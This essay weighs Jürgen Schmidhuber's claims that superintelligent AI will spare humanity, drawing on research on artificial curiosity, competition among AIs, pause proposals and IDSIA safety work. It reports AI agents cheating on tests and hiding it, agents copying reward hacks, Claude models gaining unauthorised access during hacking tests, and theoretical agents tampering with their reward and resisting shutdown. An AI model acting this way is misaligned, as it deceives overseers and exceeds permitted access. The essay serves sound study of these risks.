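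There is already some evidence that AI agents pursue instrumental goals. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of their tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. The agents set up a message board, shared methods of cheating and hid what they were doing. According to Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, they also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that goal. The agents were still trying to get a good test score, and the episode is little evidence of what far more capable machines would do to people who stood in their way. But it makes it harder to treat the search for resources and freedom of action as a purely theoretical worry.

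To explain in the podcast how a robot could be afraid, Schmidhuber described one that a bad man sometimes hits on the head. A robot that can predict pain will learn to recognise the man and hide behind a curtain when he comes in. The robot has a built-in pain sensor, so avoiding pain is one of its basic goals, and hiding from the man is an instrumental goal. It would have the same reason to hide from someone who came to switch it off, if being switched off predictably reduced its reward.

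Schmidhuber would presumably answer that space has far more to offer than Earth. It does, but a machine can want both. Earth's resources are a tiny share of the total, but they are the nearest, and a robot industry that starts here must use them first. Machines that moved into space could still harm Earth. If they surrounded the sun with collectors to catch most of its light, Earth would go dark unless they left a gap for it. The gap would use less than a billionth of the sun's energy, but a machine that is merely indifferent to people has no reason to give up even that much.

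### Curiosity about life

Schmidhuber argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and so will want to protect life, according to VoiceRank's summary of his interview with Tim Scarfe, host of *Machine Learning Street Talk*. The headline of a 2017 interview with him in The Hindu expresses the same idea, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*.

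The argument grows out of his work on artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions or compressing its data. Life on Earth is full of undiscovered regularities, and human civilisation produced AI, so an agent that destroyed them would lose much that it could learn from. If the argument works, it is better for people than the argument from indifference, because it gives the machines a reason to keep the biosphere intact. Designers would also avoid the hard problem of defining human welfare, since the protection would follow from the same drive that makes the machine a good scientist.

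The idea that AIs will be fascinated with life is in some tension with the ant comparison, in which people are too dull to be worth a superintelligence's attention. In the Falling Walls essay, Schmidhuber reconciles the two by predicting that some AIs will remain fascinated with life while most turn to the opportunities in space. He qualifies the fascination, which will last "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". That fits the reward he designed, which stops once the agent has nothing left to learn.

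Recent mathematics from Schmidhuber's group makes the point more precise. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) asked whether an agent can predict which data it can still learn from. They define Kʳ(x) as the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data x within r steps of computing. As the agent puts in more effort, r rises, and Kʳ(x) drops whenever a shorter program can produce x within the new limit. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. If, for example, each further stretch of fruitless work halved the chance, ten stretches would reduce it to less than a thousandth of its starting value, and a sensible agent would move on long before then.

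The theorem is about fixed strings, whereas living things keep changing and producing new data, so it does not prove that a machine would ever run out of things to learn from biology. It does show that curiosity would protect living things only while there was more to discover. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also warn that something that teaches a person may teach an artificial system nothing, because the two learn differently and already know different things. Even a machine that was still learning from people might not treat them well, just as biologists who are fascinated by mice keep them in cages.

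Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more radical objection. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for intelligent machines, arguing that it would lead them to do science and make art. Yudkowsky recalled in *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk at Stanford, that he replied from the audience that science does help an agent compress its observations, but the agent could earn the same reward much more easily another way.

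Suppose the agent builds a device that writes a million 1s, encrypts them with a secret 256-bit key, and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the string looks random and takes about a million bits to store. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the string with the key and a short decoding program, perhaps 2,000 bits in all, which earns it a reward of 998,000. The device then picks a new key and starts again. The key has to stay outside the agent until the device reveals it, or the agent would have nothing to learn, but the procedure doesn't require people, animals or even an interesting universe.

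This is a serious objection because the device does exactly what the reward specifies. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, raised a similar difficulty, which he credited to Rayhawk: not everything interesting by Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to people. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argues more generally that no simple goal is enough to secure a good future. Schmidhuber almost certainly knew of this argument, since he co-edited the volume in which it appeared.

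The longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), extends the argument to boredom. People value variety for its own sake, but an efficient agent would explore only until it had found the best option, and then repeat it. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that exploring would take a very long time if the task was to expand through the galaxy. That would delay the repetition, but it gives the agent no reason to preserve people in the meantime.

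Schmidhuber could better defend his argument by pointing out that he meant curiosity to help an agent reach other goals, such as finding energy and avoiding damage. An agent that spent its life decoding its own puzzles would neglect these goals and might not last long, so competition could weed out such agents. But if other goals keep the machine's curiosity on useful subjects, those goals also determine what it does with people, and the argument no longer shows that a curious machine would leave people alone without anyone having to specify that it should.

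### Many rival machines

Schmidhuber also uses the argument from competition to reject the idea of one all-powerful AI. In his Falling Walls essay, he complains that science fiction too often has a single AI dominating everything. He thinks it more realistic to expect a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, many of them generated automatically, competing and collaborating in rapidly changing "AI ecologies". If one machine acquired a dangerous goal, others would have their own reasons to stop it, because a machine that seized everything would take their resources too.

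The machines would also have selfish reasons to help each other. In the podcast, Schmidhuber describes robots with tasks that none of them can do alone. Each maximises only its own reward but soon learns to look after a damaged partner, because it needs the partner's help. On this view, altruism results naturally from egoism among agents that learn.

*Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), Schmidhuber's reply to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a less reassuring account of competition. He argued that once somebody publishes a practical self-improving AI that can be given any goal, users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. He concluded that attempts to ensure that every AI is provably friendly are doomed. In his view, physical laws and the available resources will determine which goals help their AIs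 to multiply, and the survivors will decide afterwards which values were good.

This is a plausible account of how competition works, but such competition would give people no particular protection. Selection favours machines that are good at getting resources and making more machines, and caring about humans helps with neither unless humans have something to offer. Rivals that keep each other in check can also do great harm to third parties. In the late nineteenth century no single European power could dominate the others, and their rivalry sped up the seizure of Africa. The robots in Schmidhuber's example look after each other because they need each other, but he predicts that machines will eventually not need people.

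The argument also assumes that the machines will go wrong in different ways, so that the sound ones can restrain the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how bad behaviour spreads among today's AI agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade getting round the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. In many of the experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, with labels showing which the system had accepted.

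| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged (and nearly always rejected) | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without this. When agents were told in their team's instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else do it. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings. When agents could see one cheater's unlabelled work, 61 of 80 cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per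 cent cheated despite a warning.

These results are evidence against the idea that having many agents is a safeguard in itself, since agents that rarely cheated alone did so readily alongside others. They are weaker evidence about the variety Schmidhuber has in mind, because the figures in the table all come from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. It accounted for four fifths of the agents, so most teams consisted of copies. Results differed widely when Vaid tried other models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed population might therefore resist the spread of cheating better, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did.

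The cheating also did not carry over in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. The experiments involved only programming tasks, with no bystanders whom the cheating could harm. They bear on whether machines will restrain each other's misconduct, but Schmidhuber's argument also requires that this restraint would keep people safe.

### From losing control to extinction

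A commenter on LessWrong argues that Schmidhuber's position points towards human extinction. Schmidhuber does not predict extinction, and inferring it from his praise of ever greater complexity requires two premises. The first is that machines more complex than people, and better at science, will become more powerful and end up in control. The second is that losing control would soon kill people, one way or another.

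Schmidhuber himself forecasts that people will lose control to machines, so the disagreement is about whether people could survive for long without power. Those who think they could not can point out that people need breathable air, crops and a narrow range of temperatures, while an industry of robots needs none of these and could ruin them without intending any harm. People who had lost control could not stop it. But it is not certain that people without power would die out. The powerful sometimes spare the weak, particularly when doing so takes few resources, and machines with the resources of a solar system would need almost none of them to spare people.

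Schmidhuber's arguments are more convincing together than separately. If most AIs left for space and a few stayed fascinated by life, those few might protect the Earth. They would have to become strong enough to keep the others away early in the expansion into space, while the machines still used the same land, mines and power stations as people.

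## Why does Schmidhuber oppose a pause, and do his colleagues agree?

If the most dangerous stage comes early, while machines and people still use the same land and power stations, slowing down might help by giving people more time to work on safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but does not ask for a pause.

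Schmidhuber told *The Guardian* that May that nobody could or should stop AI research. In June, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, in an episode titled *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he called the letters "weird". He thought some of their writers were "just seeking attention", because AI dystopias attract more of it than documentaries about AI in healthcare. Some of them may be, but that isn't evidence about the size of the risk, since people who want attention can still be right. Predictions that robots will fill the galaxy also attract attention.

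### Can anyone stop it?

Schmidhuber argues that a worldwide moratorium would need states with very different goals to agree, and that some would not take part. A country that stopped alone would fall behind.

Whether this is right depends partly on how dangerous the states think AI is. Suppose that when one of two states continues and the other stops, the first gains 10 points and the second loses 10. If both do the same, neither gains an advantage. If either continues, there could be a catastrophe, in which each would lose 100 points. If they think the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a state that continues alone can expect 10 − 5 = 5 points, which is better than the 0 it would get if both stopped. Both will therefore continue, as Schmidhuber predicts. At 20 per cent, a state that continues alone can expect 10 − 20 = −10 points, so each would rather stop if the other does too.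 But if its rival continues, a state that stops faces the same risk and loses another 10 points. A treaty can work in this case, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

Earlier treaties show how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of all stockpiles its members had declared. Training the largest AI models would be easier to monitor than biology, since it takes big data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But this advantage would not last. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber says it does, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost ten million in ten years. A moratorium could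 therefore delay dangerous systems more reliably than prevent them permanently.

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on proposals for AI safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed joint statements at three meetings of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Hinton signed two of them. In one statement, which Fortune (2024) reported, the signatories asked countries to set up national authorities to respond to AI incidents, and eventually an international body to prevent the development of dangerous models.

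Governments have been slower to act, which supports Schmidhuber. When Nobel laureates and former heads of state called for international limits on AI in September 2025, Transformer judged in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* that the call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It soon had more than 1,500 signatures, including Hinton's and Bengio's, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

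In their most recent letter, scientists asked for less than a pause. On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for a new international body to write rules for confining AI models with hacking skills and keep a register of escapes (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Laboratories could continue their research under it. Rival states might find this easier to accept than a pause, because each has its own reasons to keep its companies' models from escaping.

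Some American politicians want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law. Schmidhuber has worked on recursive self-improvement since 1987. The narrower ban illustrates his objection, because his posts are in Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Japan, where an American law would not stop the work.

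Companies can also slow down without a treaty. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. This is far from a moratorium, but it shows that competition has not made restraint impossible.

Schmidhuber also claims that nobody should stop AI research, because about 95 per cent of it aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. This argument is weak against the 2023 letter, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected a network that detects cancer cells in microscope images, like the one his team built in 2012. The argument is stronger now that the largest general models do some of the research themselves. Pausing those models would delay useful discoveries, perhaps including medical treatments,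 so supporters of a pause have to argue that the reduction in risk justifies the delay.

### What buyers want

In the June 2023 interview, Schmidhuber said that nobody can stop AI, but people can channel it. He sees "a tremendous bias towards good AI, meaning AI that is good for humans". He argues that most of the money goes into helpful systems because companies need customers, and customers want systems that help them. He adds that defenders can use the same tools as bad actors. In January 2025, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* again covered commercial pressure for friendly AI.

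A company does have this incentive, because it will lose users if its assistant insults them or deletes their files. But customers can punish only what they notice, and they have less reason to care about harm to others. The argument also holds only if a company that wants a well-behaved system knows how to build one.

The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence against that last assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, because a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security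 and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so customers would not have seen quite the same behaviour. Still, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to avoid these faults, and had already described both in earlier models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out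 misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

This supports Schmidhuber's view that the present risk is low, but it is a problem for his argument that commercial pressure protects people by making AI friendly. If people are safe mainly because the models are still too weak, that protection will shrink as the models improve. It may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data and again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

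An obvious remedy is to test the models more thoroughly before selling them, but good results are hard to interpret. Companies report scores on alignment tests, yet Cotra notes that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Buyers are even less able to judge what the scores mean.

Whether good tools can counter bad ones depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. But an attacker needs to release a new biological virus only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Schmidhuber also favours open-source AI, which gives defenders everywhere access to good tools. It gives attackers the same access, and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

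### Hydrogen bombs

Schmidhuber says he is "much more worried" about hydrogen bombs, a 60-year-old technology that he says could destroy civilisation in two hours. He is right that this danger needs no new inventions. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, many of them ready to launch at short notice, while no AI has yet killed people on anything like the scale that a nuclear war could.

But one danger does not make another smaller, and governments can work on both. In *The Guardian*, Schmidhuber compared nuclear bombs with the dangers of the AI of 2023, while the people he was answering were worried mainly about later systems. He expects those systems too, so a fair comparison would compare nuclear weapons with the machines he predicts.

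The ranking also depends on what one counts. A nuclear war could kill billions of people within months, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild. For this reason the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Hinton puts the chance of human extinction through AI within the next few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Constantin reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science". Huang has a point, since such numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. His answer shows why even a rough estimate could justify precautions, but not that 10 per cent is the right estimate.

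Nuclear weapons are also a poor example for someone who thinks rival states cannot restrain a technology together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but they agreed to limit nuclear testing, to discourage other countries from getting the bomb, and later to destroy thousands of missiles. Both judged these agreements worth having, although the danger remained.

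In the June 2023 interview, Schmidhuber conceded that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". That concedes little, because nobody can prove that any technology will stay safe forever. It would be more useful to know how likely he thinks a disaster is and how much risk he would accept. He supports alignment research but doubts that anyone can fully control the goals of advanced systems. If he is right that people cannot stop AI or fully control its goals, the case for safety research is stronger, because little else is left to try.

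### Safety research at IDSIA

The institute says its ethics work concerns transparency and fairness in systems already in use, such as whether a person can find out why a program rejected an application, or whether the program treats one group worse than another. No statement by the institute on human extinction was found. This is not evidence that its staff agree with Schmidhuber, and some people who worked there have studied the dangers of general AI in detail.

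In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, made its first grants for AI safety, funded largely by Elon Musk. One of just under $200,000 went to Bas Steunebrink at IDSIA, who had helped to found NNAISENSE. Steunebrink wanted to keep self-improving machines benevolent without relying on the kind of proofs the Gödel machine requires. His machine would change itself in many small steps as it gained experience. Its teachers would control what it learned and put it under pressure to see whether it kept to the limits they had set. These tests would cover only the situations the teachers had thought of, and the machine might behave differently once it could tell that the lessons were over. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper that presented the idea, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), so his doubts about controlling AI have not kept him from working on the problem.

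Mark Ring, also at IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, then in Paris, had asked a more basic question in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They took an ideal agent modelled on AIXI and gave it a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and can change what it perceives in any way it likes. They then considered what four kinds of agent would do with the box:

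| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Feeds itself the highest reward |
| A goal, judged by what it observes | Makes itself see the goal achieved |
| Correct predictions | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Has no lasting use for it, because false observations teach it nothing about the world |

Suppose a reward-seeking agent earns 0.6 points per step by doing its job, and the box can show it 1 point per step. Over 1,000 steps it will get 600 points for working and 1,000 for using the box, so it uses the box. It might then leave everybody alone if nobody could interfere with it. But Ring and Orseau also made the agent mortal, by letting the environment alter its code. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that somebody will switch it off for good, the agent can expect only about 632 of its 1,000 points. It can no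 longer raise its reward per step, so it can gain only by making sure that nobody interferes. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable conditions, such an agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

The knowledge-seeking agent did best, which slightly favours artificial curiosity. Seeking the truth keeps the agent from deceiving itself but gives it no reason to treat people well.

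Hutter, who had noted years before that AIXI might threaten its teacher, helped to develop the argument about reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), he and two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, imagined a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience so far whether it is rewarded for the number on the box or for whatever number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If that earns a full reward, the agent has no further reason to care how the world is going, but it has a reason to guard the camera against anyone who might take the paper away, and to put ever more energy and resources into doing so.

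Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in this way, with catastrophic consequences. They assumed, among other things, that the agent plans ahead in an unfamiliar world, that it loses little by experimenting, and that it could defeat people who tried to stop it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has questioned whether this applies to real systems, since training a model with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them and need not make the model pursue reward as a goal. The argument is therefore more convincing for agents built like AIXI than for today's language models. But Schmidhuber and Hutter spent years trying to define such agents, and Hutter has now co-written an argument that they would probably be disastrous.

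### Legg and other former colleagues

Shane Legg disagrees with Schmidhuber most openly. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Hutter at IDSIA, and ended it by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that people should prepare carefully. In a June 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen, rather than nuclear weapons, close behind. He put the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. DeepMind, which he had co-founded the year before, was then almost unknown, so the charge of attention-seeking hardly fits him.

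In 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. So did Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, who did their doctorates with Hutter in Australia, and Tom Schaul and Klaus Greff, two former members of Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA. Neither Schmidhuber nor Hutter is among the hundreds of signatories named on the statement's main page. Hutter's absence is weak evidence of his views, given the paper he had published the year before.

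Former colleagues who think the risk of extinction is serious do not necessarily want a pause. Legg signed the statement as Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind, which is trying to build the kind of machine he warns about.
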